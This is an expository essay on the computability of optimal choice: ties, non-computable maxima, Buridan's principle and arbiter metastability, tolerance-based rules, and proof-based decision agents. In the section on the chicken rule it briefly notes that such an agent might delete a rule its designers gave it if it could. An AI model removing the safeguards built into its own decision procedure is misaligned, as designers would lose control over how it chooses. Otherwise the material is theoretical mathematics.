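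Conversely, any closed choice problem can be expressed as a search for a best action. An option has utility 1 − 2^-k if the process rules it out at step k, and utility 1 if the process never rules it out. The two problems are therefore equally hard, which also follows from combining results in *How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?* (2009) and *Closed Choice and a Uniform Low Basis Theorem* (2010).

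An agent that may revise its choice can start with any action and switch whenever it rules out the current one. With n actions it switches at most n − 1 times, and its final choice is a best action, though it may never know that the choice is final. According to the survey *Weihrauch Complexity in Computable Analysis* (2017), no method can guarantee fewer switches. Each additional action therefore makes the problem harder, in the sense that one use of a hypothetical device that solves any choice among n actions isn't enough to solve every choice among n + 1.

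The agent can, however, find a best action by using a two-action device several times. It can ask the device about every pair of actions at once, and each answer means that one action is at least as good as the other. There is always an action from which chains of these comparisons lead to every other action, and that action is a best one. If the comparisons form a cycle, the actions in it are tied.

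The survey also shows that choosing a best action from two is strictly easier than LPO, which amounts to deciding whether two utilities are equal. An agent that could detect ties could always choose a best action, but a single use of a device that chooses between two actions would not let it detect ties.

The best action can be computed if the agent knows in advance that all the utilities are different. Katayama proves that a program can then compare any two actions, discard the worse one, and repeat until one is left. This condition is stronger than necessary, because the agent needs to know only that there is a single best action. If the utilities are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4, Katayama's method may never finish comparing the second action with the third, but an agent that runs all the comparisons in parallel will still confirm that the first action beats both others.

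### One decision or a method for all decisions

Suppose action A is worth 0.5 and action B is worth 0.5 + x, where x is the earlier number whose sign depends on the first run of a hundred 0s in the digits of π, and which is 0 if there is no such run. One program prints "A" and another prints "B", and at least one of them names a best action, even if nobody knows which. Likewise, for any finite list of choices, each among finitely many actions, some table of fixed answers is correct.

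The proofs above therefore show that no single program can return a correct answer for every decision problem. They don't identify a particular decision that is too hard for every program. *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (Brattka, 2016) calls this the difference between uniform and non-uniform computability, and finds it in several theorems of ordinary mathematics. For example, every computable function on the interval from 0 to 1 that starts below 0 and ends above 0 equals 0 at some computable point, but no single program can find such a point for every such function.

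An agent gains little from knowing that one of two fixed answers is correct, because it still has to find out which. And for an infinite sequence of decisions, a table of fixed answers is not always possible. If an agent faces the choice defined by program 1 on the first day, the choice defined by program 2 on the second, and so on, no program chooses correctly every day, even if its designer knows the whole sequence of problems in advance.

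### A best action that no program can compute

If the actions form a continuum, there can be a single decision for which no program computes a best action. Grzegorczyk asked whether every computable function on the interval from 0 to 1 attains its maximum at a computable number. Brattka recounts that Lacombe and Specker independently proved in the late 1950s that some do not. Specker's 1959 proof was later reprinted as *Der Satz vom Maximum in der Rekursiven Analysis* (1990), and Richter and Wong also cite a 1958 counterexample by Kreisel.

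One way to construct such a function is to cover all the computable numbers with intervals that are too short to cover everything.

1. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Run them in parallel, asking program e for a fraction within 2^-(e+3) of the number it computes. Many programs never answer, and some answers are meaningless, but this does no harm.
2. Whenever program e answers with a fraction q, add to a list the interval between q − 2^-(e+2) and q + 2^-(e+2), without its endpoints.
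3. Every computable number has a program, so it lies inside one of these intervals. The length of the interval for program e is 2^-(e+1), so the total length is at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The intervals therefore miss some numbers between 0 and 1, and all the numbers they miss are uncomputable.
4. For the kth interval on the list, let h_k(x) be the distance from x to the nearer endpoint if x is inside the interval, and 0 otherwise. Define

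f(x) = 1 − Σ 2^-k · h_k(x), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

A program can compute f from approximations to x, because each h_k is computable and is at most 1/8, which limits the error from cutting the sum short. f equals 1 outside the intervals and is less than 1 inside any of them. Its maximum is therefore 1, but it reaches that maximum only at uncomputable numbers.

Suppose f(x) is the utility of turning a dial to x. Whatever computable setting an agent chooses, another setting is strictly better. The agent can still get as close to the maximum utility as it likes, because some fractions lie arbitrarily close to an uncovered number. In this example, an agent that chose every binary digit of x by tossing a coin would have at least an even chance of picking a best setting, but it could never confirm that it had succeeded.

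Specker's own construction uses a tree to show why a continuum of actions is so different from a finite set. Each infinite path through a binary tree records one answer for every problem on the infinite list of choices between A and B, turning left for A and right for B. The construction cuts off a branch as soon as some program on the list stops with an output that proves one of the branch's answers wrong. The remaining tree still has an infinite path, because every problem has a correct answer. But no infinite path is computable, because a program that followed one would choose correctly on every problem, which no program can do. A single real number can encode an entire path, and so the answers to infinitely many choices.

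Brattka shows that finding a best point on an interval is exactly as hard as finding an infinite path through such a tree. For a computable function, at least one best point is always *low*, which means that the halting problem for programs that can consult its digits is equivalent to the ordinary halting problem. Such a point is also *limit-computable*, which means that a program can output guesses that converge to it, but has no general way to tell when they are close.

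### When even a rough approximation is impossible

Even an action close to a best one cannot always be computed. Suppose an investor puts a share x of a fund into asset B and the rest into asset A, and the utility is (1 − x)a + xb. The best share is 1 if b > a and 0 if a > b, and every share is best if a = b. A program that always came within 0.4 of a best share would have to output at most 0.4 whenever A was better and at least 0.6 whenever B was better. If the assets are tied, the program must still produce an output after reading finitely many fractions, and those fractions are also consistent with either asset being slightly better. The program would give the same output in both of those cases, so it would be wrong in at least one.

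Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) prove a general theorem of this kind in *Computability of Optimizers*. If the best action jumps by a distance κ as a problem's parameters vary, then, under certain conditions, no program can compute it for all parameters with an error below κ/2. They apply the theorem to portfolio optimisation, linear programming and the training of neural networks, among other problems. An iterative algorithm may converge to a best action in every case, but no computable stopping rule can guarantee that it is close to one when it stops. The theorem concerns distance from the best action, not loss of utility. For example, when the investor's two assets are almost equally good, even the worst split between them loses almost nothing.

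As possible solutions, Lee and colleagues mention quantum computers and the Blum-Shub-Smale machine, an idealised computer that works with exact real numbers. The Blum-Shub-Smale machine is defined as being able to compare two real numbers in one step, which ordinary computers cannot do in general. Quantum computers would not help, because ordinary programs can simulate them, though slowly, and so can compute anything a quantum computer can.

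Methods that repeatedly look for an exact best action can fail even when a computable one exists. Boche and colleagues study a popular method that optimises one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. They construct a function made of flat pieces that has infinitely many computable best points, but for which some steps of the method are uncomputable. For another function, the method always converges to an uncomputable best point, although computable ones exist.

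### Conditions that restore a computable best action

If a computable function on an interval has only one best point, a program can find it by elimination. It divides the interval into small pieces, computes the maximum on each, and discards a piece once it has confirmed that the piece's maximum is below the overall maximum. Every piece that doesn't contain the best point is eventually discarded, so at most two neighbouring pieces remain, and they locate the point to within their combined length. Smaller pieces give greater accuracy. The program can stop when only these pieces are left, whereas an agent with several best actions can't tell when it has eliminated enough.

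Richter and Wong prove that a computable best action also exists under a condition that economists often assume, *quasiconcavity*. A utility function u is quasiconcave if a mixture of two bundles of goods is never worse than both of them:

u(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ min(u(x), u(y)) for every λ between 0 and 1

With a single good, this means utility can't fall and then rise again, so it can't have two separate peaks. The function f above violates the condition because it dips inside every interval. According to the theorem, if a consumer's utility function is computable and quasiconcave, then for any computable prices and income, at least one of the best bundles the consumer can afford is computable.

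The proof takes the bundles whose utility is within a small tolerance of the highest available and lets that tolerance shrink to zero.

- If these bundles close in on a single point, a program can compute it. The program examines a grid of bundles, and quasiconcavity ensures that the grid does not miss a narrow peak. Every bundle between a near-best bundle and a region of other near-best bundles is also near-best, so a fine enough grid must include some of them.
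- If they don't close in on a point, then with one good there is a whole stretch of quantities that are all best. The stretch contains a fraction, which is computable. With several goods, the proof fixes the quantity of one of them at a suitable fraction and repeats the argument for the rest.

The proof doesn't show how to tell which case applies, so it guarantees that each problem has a best bundle but doesn't give a method for finding one. The investor's utility function shows that there may be no such method. It is linear in x and therefore quasiconcave, and 0 or 1 is always a best share. But no program can compute a best share from a and b for every pair of assets.

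Richter and Wong do show that if the best bundle is unique for all prices and incomes, one program can compute it from the prices and the income. *Strict* quasiconcavity, which requires a mixture of two different bundles to be strictly better than the worse of them, guarantees uniqueness. The preferences of someone who considers two brands of coffee equally good do not meet this condition. This person should buy only the cheaper brand, but if the prices are equal, every way of dividing the money between the brands is best.

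## Why no deadline is long enough for every pair of values

An agent often has to act by a certain time, but the comparison algorithm needs more rounds the closer two utilities are, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for every pair. In *Buridan's Principle* (2012), written in 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues that physical devices, animals and people have the same difficulty. According to Lamport, nothing can always make a *discrete* decision, one between separate outcomes such as left and right, within a bounded time if the decision depends on an input that varies continuously.

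### The ass between two bales

The principle takes its name from Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher. In the story, an ass stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose one over the other. In Lamport's version, the bales are at positions 0 and 1 on a line, the ass starts at x, and A_t(x) is its position after time t. The proof has three premises:

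1. The ass may start anywhere between the bales, so x can take any value from 0 to 1.
2. An ass that is at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1.
3. For any fixed t, A_t(x) is a continuous function of x.

A continuous function that equals 0 at one end of an interval and 1 at the other takes every value in between, so some starting point leaves the ass at 0.5 at time t. All starting points close enough to that one also leave it between the bales. This is true for every t, including one long enough for the ass to starve.

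The third premise is the most open to question. Lamport defends it for any system that obeys reasonable ordinary differential equations, since known theorems then imply continuity. He knows of no equally general theorem for partial differential equations, but notes that physicists have usually required continuity of any meaningful theory. *Events of low probability*, a forum post about the principle, adds that under the usual conditions, the effect of a small change in the starting point grows at most exponentially with time. Suppose two starting points a distance d apart lead to positions at most d · e^(Lt) apart after time t, for some constant L. The positions 0 and 1 are 1 apart, so the starting points that leave the ass between the bales must fill an interval at least e^(−Lt) wide. The interval's width may shrink very quickly as t grows, but it never reaches zero.

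The proof allows every ass to reach a bale eventually. Suppose that an ass starting at x is at position min(1, t · max(0, 2x − 1)) after t minutes, for all t ≥ 1. If it starts at 0.5 or less, it is at the left bale after one minute. If it starts at 0.51, it reaches the right bale after 50 minutes, and if it starts at 0.501, after 500. This time grows without limit as the start approaches 0.5 from above, so no deadline is long enough for every ass.

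Lamport's modern example is a driver who stops at a railway crossing with no gate and goes on when it seems safe. Let the train reach the crossing at time 0 and the car at time x. A car that arrives long before the train is on the far side of the track at time 0, and one that arrives after the train is still on the near side. By continuity, some arrival time puts the car in the middle of the track at time 0, and because the track has width, a whole range of arrival times puts it somewhere on the track. A driver in this range would hesitate, perhaps switching between brake and accelerator, even though both crossing promptly and waiting would have been safe. A gate makes a collision less likely but cannot rule it out, since a gate that comes down on a hesitating car may slow it and leave it in the train's path.

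Lamport considers it an open question whether this causes real accidents. The post *Events of low probability* describes a 2015 crash in Valhalla, New York. A driver stopped near the tracks, and the barrier came down on the car. The driver got out to look, got back in and drove in front of the train. A commentator quoted in the post thinks difficulty judging the time may have contributed, but the driver may also not have understood the danger.

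### The arbiter problem

In computer engineering, an *arbiter* is a device that makes a discrete decision from a continuous input. A processor needs one whenever it deals with equipment that doesn't share its clock. Suppose a disk signals the processor by raising a voltage from 0 volts (representing 0) to 5 volts (representing 1), and the processor checks this voltage before every instruction. If it checks while the voltage is rising, it may read 2.5 volts, which some of its circuits treat as 0 and others as 1. All parts of the processor have to act on the same answer, though it hardly matters whether they respond to the disk now or one instruction later.

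*Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011) describes a spacecraft that destroyed its own power supply during tests. Two circuits had read the same signal but settled on different values, which caused too many units to switch on at once.

The circuit that stores the bit, a *flip-flop*, has two stable states and a balance point between them, like a ball on a ridge between two valleys. Engineers call the state near the balance point *metastable*. Let V be the voltage difference between the two halves of the circuit, whose sign determines the bit. Near the balance point, V grows exponentially from its starting value V₀:

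V(t) = V₀ · e^(t/τ)

The constant τ depends on the circuit, and Ginosar estimates it at 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for a fast chip of the time. If the circuit settles when V reaches size V₁, it takes

t = τ · ln(V₁ / |V₀|)

Halving the starting difference V₀ adds a fixed delay of about 0.69τ, much as halving the gap between two utilities adds one round to the comparison algorithm's bound. If V₀ is exactly 0, the circuit in this model never settles.

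The circuit is still undecided at time t only if |V₀| is less than V₁ · e^(−t/τ). Kinniment (2009) treats all starting points as equally probable, so very few are close to the balance point. The chance that a metastable circuit is still undecided at time t is then e^(−t/τ).

Designers use this by adding a wait before anything else reads the circuit's output. In Ginosar's example, a clock ticks a billion times a second and the input changes a hundred million times a second. A flip-flop becomes metastable if the input changes within a 20-picosecond window around a tick, which happens two million times a second. Waiting for one more tick gives the circuit 100τ to settle and reduces the expected failure rate to one in 4 × 10^29 years. The safety margin depends heavily on τ. If heat and low voltage make τ ten times as long, the circuit can fail every minute or two, even if the input changes only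 a thousand times a second. Waiting for a second tick extends the time between failures to about a month, and waiting for a third extends it to more than a thousand years.

### Objections to the principle

Many engineers rejected the continuity argument at first. A flip-flop always ends up in one of two separate states, so its behaviour seemed to be discontinuous. Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, a paper they wrote in 1976, reply by looking at the device's whole output over time instead of its final state. They treat two outputs as close if they nearly agree for a long time, which is also why a very late button press was close to no press at all. A device that outputs 1 after a billion years is then close to one that never decides. We can get from an early 1 to an early 0 without a jump by delaying the 1 further and further, passing through an output with no decision,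 and then moving the 0 forward from the distant future. The proof then takes three steps:

1. The output over time depends continuously on the input.
2. The possible inputs form a connected space, so the outputs do too.
3. The outputs that contain a decision before a given time r fall into separate pieces, one for each decision.

Some inputs must therefore produce no decision by time r.

The most common suggestion is that the agent should do something by default when it can't decide. The driver could wait whenever it is unclear whether there is time to cross. Lamport replies that the driver must then decide whether the case is unclear. At some arrival times the driver clearly has time to cross, and at others the default clearly applies. By continuity, there are times in between at which the driver dithers over which case it is. A 2008 newspaper article made a similar mistake when it proposed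 settling very close elections by tossing a coin, since the candidates could go to court over whether the result was close enough.

Others argue that noise prevents long delays, just as tiny vibrations prevent anyone from balancing a ball on a knife edge. Lamport accepts that noise makes it impossible to starve the ass on purpose, but the ass can still starve by accident. If the ball lands at a random position, a vibration is as likely to keep it balanced as to knock it off. Lamport and Palais treat noise as another unpredictable input, so noise changes which inputs cause a long delay, but some inputs still do.

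Quantum mechanics is a harder case, because some measurements have only discrete results. The spin of an electron along a given direction is always up or down. Lamport imagines an arbiter that gives an electron a spin according to the signal, then uses a magnet to deflect it up into one detector or down into another. For the arbiter to answer in bounded time, the electron must start in a bounded region. By the uncertainty principle, its speed then has no upper limit, so there is a small chance that it passes the magnet too fast to be deflected much and flies between the detectors. This argument covers only one device. Lamport admits he has no general argument, and in 2012 he said only that newer theories of measurement might supply one.

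No experiment can show that a decision takes unbounded time, because an arbiter that hangs for a week might still decide within a year. Lamport compares the principle to Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, which measurements can support only approximately. In practice, we should expect some decisions to take far longer than usual. Lamport reports that a test circuit designed to find the balance point can make an arbiter hang for milliseconds when it normally decides within a microsecond.

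### Symmetry and continuity

Discussions of the ass often merge two problems. In the traditional one, the bales are equally good and equally near, so nothing about them favours either side. A habit of going right when the bales are equal would solve that problem but not Lamport's, because his proof doesn't require the bales or the ass to be symmetrical. *Events of low probability* explains that an ass with a preference for the right still has a balance point left of centre, where the preference exactly offsets the shorter walk to the left bale.

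Symmetry can also occur without a continuity problem. If a program is given two utilities as fractions and both are 1/2, it can confirm the tie, choose the first option on its list and stop, even though neither option is better.

### Ways around the principle

The simplest way to avoid indecision is to fix the action in advance. A driver who always waits for the train at a crossing never dithers, but few drivers would wait for an hour.

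Another way, which sometimes helps, is to allow intermediate options. Someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each. But suppose an aeroplane is flying towards a stationary balloon. The pilot can't stop, but can pass the balloon on any side, which is a continuous range of options. If the plane starts far to the left, it passes on the left, and likewise for right, above and below. Lamport uses a theorem of topology to prove that some starting positions then lead to a collision. Roughly, a loop of starting positions leads to a loop of paths around the balloon. Shrinking the first loop to a point also shrinks the second, which must then cross the balloon.

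The third way is to remove the time limit. A driver approaching a tree in the middle of the road can slow down according to how directly the car is heading for it, and stop before hitting it. The driver may then take a long time to choose a side, but won't crash. Similarly, a processor without a fixed clock could wait for its arbiter to settle before starting the next instruction.

In *Newtonian Arbiters Cannot be Proven Correct*, Mendler and Stroup show that an arbiter can fail even with unlimited time to decide. Their arbiter controls access to a resource that only one of two processors may use at once. They assume that it eventually grants some request if requests persist, and never withdraws a grant while the request lasts. If its response also varies continuously with its inputs, then it eventually grants both requests for some pairs of request times. The pairs for which it grants the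 first request form an open region, as do the pairs for which it grants the second. Together these regions cover a connected space, so they must overlap. A designer can avoid double grants by letting the arbiter wait forever on some inputs, which Mendler and Stroup think an arbiter in common use probably does. They add that commercial arbiters are still extremely reliable.

No digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or detect metastability, but *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) presents circuits that limit its spread. For example, a *multiplexer* outputs one of two inputs according to a control bit. If both inputs are 1, the output should be 1 even while the control bit is unsettled. An ordinary multiplexer may produce an unsettled output in this case, but adding two gates prevents it. Similarly, an agent can compute the highest utility without knowing which action has it.

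The method has limits for programs in general. Bund, Leshem and Medina (2026) prove in *Metastability-Containing Turing Machines* that no program can always compute how many different outputs another program could give, depending on how its unsettled input bits settle. If the other program has a known time limit, one can count the outputs by trying every combination of the unsettled bits, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional bit.

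### Responsibility for indecision

If the principle applies to people, even a quick and sensible person would remain undecided past the deadline in some situations. This suggests an asymmetry between actions and omissions, because indecision could excuse a failure to act but not an action. For example, a driver who failed to brake in time may have been stuck between two acceptable choices. The failure might still be wrong even if the driver is not to blame for it.

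It also complicates the usual account of *akrasia* (acting against one's own better judgement), which philosophers commonly regard as irrational. A person who judges that leaving now is best but is still in the chair a minute later may be weak-willed, or may not have finished turning the judgement into a decision. Similarly, a theory of choice can include a rule that agents act on their degrees of belief, but the rule can't reasonably require them always to finish by a fixed time.

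These points are correct about what is possible, but they are a weak excuse in practice. If the chance of remaining stuck falls exponentially over time, indecision is unlikely to explain a long delay. A driver may also be to blame for approaching so fast that there was little time to decide.

### How the principle differs from semi-decidability

Both results depend on continuity. Booij's *Extensional constructive real analysis via locators* (2018) cites the well-known fact that a computable function from the real numbers to the whole numbers must be constant if its output depends only on the number and not on how the number is presented. MacIver's argument about choosing between lotteries and Lamport's argument about Buridan's ass are of the same kind.

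Buridan's Principle limits how quickly a device can decide across a whole range of inputs, while semi-decidability concerns whether a program ever stops on a particular input. If exact ties are ruled out, the program always stops, but no deadline is long enough for every input.

The results also differ in what counts as success. An arbiter is allowed to give either answer when its input is near the balance point, but it has difficulty giving one at all. A program can always give an answer by running 20 rounds of the comparison algorithm and taking the first option if the comparison is still unresolved, though that option may be the worse one. The program can tell exactly when to use this default because it counts rounds in whole numbers and compares fractions. Continuity causes trouble only where the computer turns physical signals into bits, and a short wait there makes failure extremely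 rare.

Waiting helps much less with exact ties. Chip designers can rely on waiting because a signal seldom starts very close to the balance point. But utilities can be equal for reasons unrelated to chance, such as when two plans lead to the same result.

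## Choosing an action within a tolerance of the best

An agent that can accept a small loss of utility does not have to wait for close comparisons to settle. Suppose it has finitely many actions and is content with any action whose utility is within some *tolerance* ε of the highest available, where ε is a fraction greater than 0. It can then use the following rule:

1. For each action, compute a fraction within ε/2 of its utility.
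2. Take the action with the highest fraction. If several actions share the highest fraction, take the first of them on the list.

The rule always stops, because the program for each utility delivers its fraction in finite time and comparing fractions is decidable. To see that the rule loses at most ε, let b be the utility of a best action and c the utility of the chosen one, and let b′ and c′ be their fractions. Then

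c ≥ c′ − ε/2 ≥ b′ − ε/2 ≥ b − ε.

The outer steps use the accuracy of the fractions, and the middle step holds because the agent chose the highest fraction.

For example, let actions A, B and C be worth 0.700, 0.704 and 0.650, and let ε = 0.01. The programs might return the fractions 0.703, 0.701 and 0.652, each within 0.005 of the true value. The agent then takes A, which is worth 0.004 less than B. It can't take C, because C's fraction is at most 0.655 and B's is at least 0.699. With ε = 0.002, A's fraction is at most 0.701 and B's is at least 0.703, so the agent always takes B. In general, the rule finds the best action whenever that action is worth over ε more than every other action.

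The comparison algorithm needs more precision the closer two utilities are, but this rule needs the same precision for every set of utilities. For ε = 0.01, it needs each utility approximated to within 2^-8.

An agent with two options can often stop sooner if the gap between their values is large. Konečný, Park and Thies (2024), in *Formalizing Hyperspaces and Operations on Subsets of Polish Spaces*, describe a "soft comparison" that tests x < y + 2^-n and y < x + 2^-n in parallel and stops when either test succeeds, as at least one must. But with more than two actions, using soft comparisons to eliminate one action at a time can lose more than the tolerance. With ε = 0.01 and actions worth 0.018, 0.009 and 0, the second action may beat the first and then lose to the third, for a loss of 0.018. The two-step rule avoids this by fixing every fraction before comparing any.

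### Why this does not contradict Buridan's Principle

Buridan's Principle does not limit the rule's second step, because it compares fractions rather than continuously varying inputs. Similarly, Lamport notes that a computer can safely read a bit from its memory because it never reads the bit while the bit is changing.

If a utility depends on a physical quantity, the discrete decision happens earlier, when a device turns that quantity into a fraction. A thermometer that displays whole degrees must settle on 20 or 21 when the temperature is near 20.5, and no deadline is long enough for it to do so at every temperature. Lamport states this as a law of measurement: if a measurement that takes bounded time can give a value near x and a value near z, it can also give one near any y in between. The tolerance makes either answer acceptable near a tie, but it does not guarantee that a physical device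 will produce one on time.

### Different programs for the same utilities

Suppose actions A and B are both worth exactly 1/2, and A's program always returns 1/2. If B's program also always returns 1/2, the agent takes A, which is first on the list. If B's program instead returns 1/2 + 2^-n when run with accuracy 2^-n, it is still correct, but the agent takes B. So two agents with the same utilities and tolerance can choose differently if they compute those utilities with different, equally correct programs.

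Sherman and colleagues treat such a program as nondeterministic, meaning it may give different answers to the same input. One could instead treat the two programs for 1/2 as different inputs, but then the agent would no longer be choosing based on utilities alone. No better rule can avoid this, by the topological argument described earlier.

A designer can at least make the agent consistent by fixing one program to compute each option's utility. Konečný and colleagues note that this kind of nondeterminism disappears when each object has only one representation. The agent then makes the same choice between nearly equal options every time, though that choice still depends on an arbitrary detail of the code.

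### Differences too small to notice

Another approach is to treat any two options whose values are within ε of each other as tied. Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive, so an agent that is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, drops this assumption because people cannot perfectly distinguish between utilities. In a *semiorder*, the agent prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by at least some threshold, and is otherwise indifferent.

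With a threshold of 0.01 and options worth 0.500, 0.508 and 0.516, the agent is indifferent between the first and second and between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first. Its indifference is therefore not transitive. Negative transitivity also fails, since the second option is neither better than the first nor worse than the third. The methods described earlier for computing a utility function from strict preferences rely on negative transitivity, so an observer could not apply them directly to this agent's preferences.

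Psychologists have studied such thresholds since the nineteenth century. According to *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, Weber's law of 1834 suggests that the smallest noticeable increase in a stimulus is proportional to its existing level. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) uses two thresholds, because people notice some differences only some of the time. A program can have two thresholds too. Suppose it computes each utility to within ε/2 and reports a preference only if the approximations differ by more than 2ε. It never reports a preference when the utilities differ by ε or less, and always reports one when they differ by more than 3ε. In between, the result depends on the approximations.

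### Losses that add up

Suppose an agent with ε = 0.01 holds an option worth 0.9, and someone repeatedly offers to exchange its current option for one worth 0.008 less. If the agent estimates both options again each time, its estimation errors may favour the new option every time. After 50 exchanges it would hold an option worth 0.5, although every choice was within the tolerance.

The agent can prevent this by storing the first fraction it computes for each option. It then exchanges only for an option with a higher stored fraction, so the last option's fraction is higher than the first's. By the same proof as before, the total loss is at most ε, however many exchanges there are.

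Stored fractions don't help if the agent faces a new decision each day and the daily losses add up. Instead, the agent can use a tolerance of ε/2^t for decision t, because ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … never exceeds ε. Each decision then needs one more binary place than the one before. Tolerances of ε/(t(t + 1)) also add up to at most ε, because 1/(t(t + 1)) = 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so the first T tolerances sum to ε(1 − 1/(T + 1)). At the thousandth decision, this method needs only about 20 extra binary places, compared with 1,000 for repeated halving. If the agent discounts each day's loss by a factor γ < 1, it can keep a constant tolerance of ε, and the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε for γ = 0.99.

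### How large should ε be?

Whether a given ε is small depends on the unit of utility, which is arbitrary. If a designer multiplies every utility by 1,000, ε has to grow by the same factor to allow the same choices.

Rare disasters are a particular danger. A one-in-a-million chance of an outcome worth −1,000 lowers expected utility by only 0.001, so an agent with ε = 0.01 may accept this risk even if a safe action is otherwise identical. If it does so a thousand times a day, it can expect a disaster about every three years. The tolerance has to be small compared with what is at stake over all the agent's decisions.

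A designer might set the tolerance at 1% of the difference in value between the best and worst available actions. The agent can compute this difference without knowing which actions are best and worst. But if all the actions are tied, the tolerance is 0 and the agent never finishes, so the designer must also set a fixed minimum.

### An agent that chooses by proof

Some theoretical agents find utilities by proving statements about the world. In Vladimir Slepnev's forum post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), based on an idea by Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, the world is a program U that returns a utility. The agent is a program A inside U and can read the code of both. It uses an oracle to find out what a formal system, such as standard arithmetic, can prove:

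1. If the system proves that A does not take some action a, take a immediately. This is known as the *chicken rule*.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a number u such that the system proves "if A takes a, then U returns u".
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem. There are two boxes. The first contains 1,000, and the second contains 1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. The agent may take only the second box or both. The predictor runs A itself, so it is always right. The system can prove from the code of U that taking only the second box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes only the second.

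*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* explains why step 3 fails for real numbers. Unlike fractions, real numbers have no standard form that shows which of two is larger, and their order may even depend on what A does. The post adds that equality of real numbers is undecidable even with an oracle, which is too strong for ordinary computable numbers given by their code, since a halting oracle can compare those. But in Slepnev's model U can also use the oracle, so its utilities may be numbers that no ordinary program computes, and the oracle cannot always compare these.

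In the post's solution, the agent spends t steps searching for proofs of "if A takes a, then U returns at least u", where u is a fraction, and then takes the action with the highest u it has found. This needs neither the oracle nor the chicken rule. Suppose t is large enough for the agent to find the bound of 1,000,000 for taking one box. It would then take both boxes only if it had found a bound at least as high for that action. If the system proves only true statements, that bound would have to be true, but U returns only 1,000 when the agent takes both boxes. So the agent takes one box.

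If the search ends too early, the bounds may be too loose to identify the best action. A commenter therefore suggested proving upper and lower bounds on each action's utility and waiting until the intervals no longer overlap. The agent would then choose the best action whenever all the utilities differ, but it would wait forever on an exact tie.

The post's author objected that a *spurious* proof could mislead this agent. Suppose the system quickly proves that A does not take one box. In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the system also proves "if A takes one box, then U returns 0". The agent compares 0 with 1,000 and takes both boxes, which makes the original statement true. The lower-bound method is safe here because it uses the highest bound found for each action, and a proof that one box yields at least 0 does not replace the bound of 1,000,000.

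*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how a spurious proof can arise. Suppose one action yields 5 and another yields 10, and the first value the agent tries to prove for the second action is 0.

- If the system proved that the agent takes the 5, it would also prove that the agent does not take the 10, and therefore that "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0".
- The agent would find that statement first and take the 5.
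- The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if the system proves that the agent takes the 5, then the agent takes the 5".
- By Löb's theorem, a system that proves a statement of this form also proves its conclusion. So the system proves that the agent takes the 5, and the agent does.

The commenter replied that the chicken rule prevents this. If the system proved that A does not take one box, A would take one box, so a system that proves only true statements cannot prove this. The post's author eventually accepted that the interval method could work in this setting. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a simple class of agents that search in a known order, the only search order that guarantees the best result has much the same effect as the chicken rule. But he finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could.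 His agent also compares real utilities exactly to pick the highest, the step the earlier post had questioned.

A tolerance would solve the remaining problem of ties. With the chicken rule in place, the agent could search for a proof that each action's utility lies in some interval of length at most ε, then take the action whose interval has the highest midpoint. Each midpoint is within ε/2 of the action's utility, so this is the tolerance rule with approximations obtained from proofs. It works only if the system can prove such an interval for every action.

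### Restricting the numbers

Exact comparison is possible if every utility is a fraction or another algebraic number. The agent can store an algebraic number as a polynomial and a region that contains only the intended root. For example, √2 is the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2. If the polynomials are as simple as possible, two numbers are equal exactly when they have the same polynomial and the same root.

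Another method uses a *separation bound*, a minimum distance between two numbers if they are different. Two different fractions with denominators 10 and 12 are at least 1/120 apart. If the comparison algorithm has not stopped after round 9, any gap is at most 1/128, which is less than 1/120, so the fractions are equal.

π and many logarithms need not be given up either. They belong to the *1-periods*, which are integrals of algebraic functions of one variable between algebraic endpoints. For instance, log 2 is the integral of 1/x from 1 to 2. Sertöz, Ouaknine and Worrell (2025), in *Computing transcendence and linear relations of 1-periods*, give an algorithm that decides whether two 1-periods are equal. Sums of 1-periods and their products with algebraic numbers are again 1-periods. So if there are finitely many outcomes, with algebraic probabilities and 1-period utilities, an agent can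 compare expected utilities exactly.

Suppose an agent whose utility for money is logarithmic chooses between £2 for certain and a coin toss that pays £1 or £4. The coin toss has expected utility (log 1 + log 4)/2 = log 2, so the options are tied. The algorithm can prove this tie, which approximation alone cannot do. But some of its steps are very complicated, and it does not cover products of two arbitrary 1-periods, which may arise if the probabilities are themselves integrals.

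### Limits and integrals

Expected utility can be complicated even when the probabilities and utilities are simple. It is an integral when outcomes are continuous, and it involves an infinite sum when rewards continue forever. Integrals of algebraic functions of several variables are called *periods*, and no known algorithm decides whether two of them are equal. *On Positivity and Minimality for Second-Order Holonomic Sequences* (2020) notes that a conjecture by Kontsevich and Zagier would imply that such an algorithm exists. The formula for the normal distribution is not algebraic, because it contains an exponential.

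Infinite sums are difficult to handle even when every reward is a whole number. In *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025), Boker, Henzinger and Otop ask whether some infinite sequence of rewards from a given finite set has a discounted sum that exactly equals a given fraction. Nobody knows whether a program can always answer this question. In *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026), Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues solve a version in which a finite random process with fractional probabilities generates the rewards. The probability of hitting the target exactly is a fraction that a program can compute.

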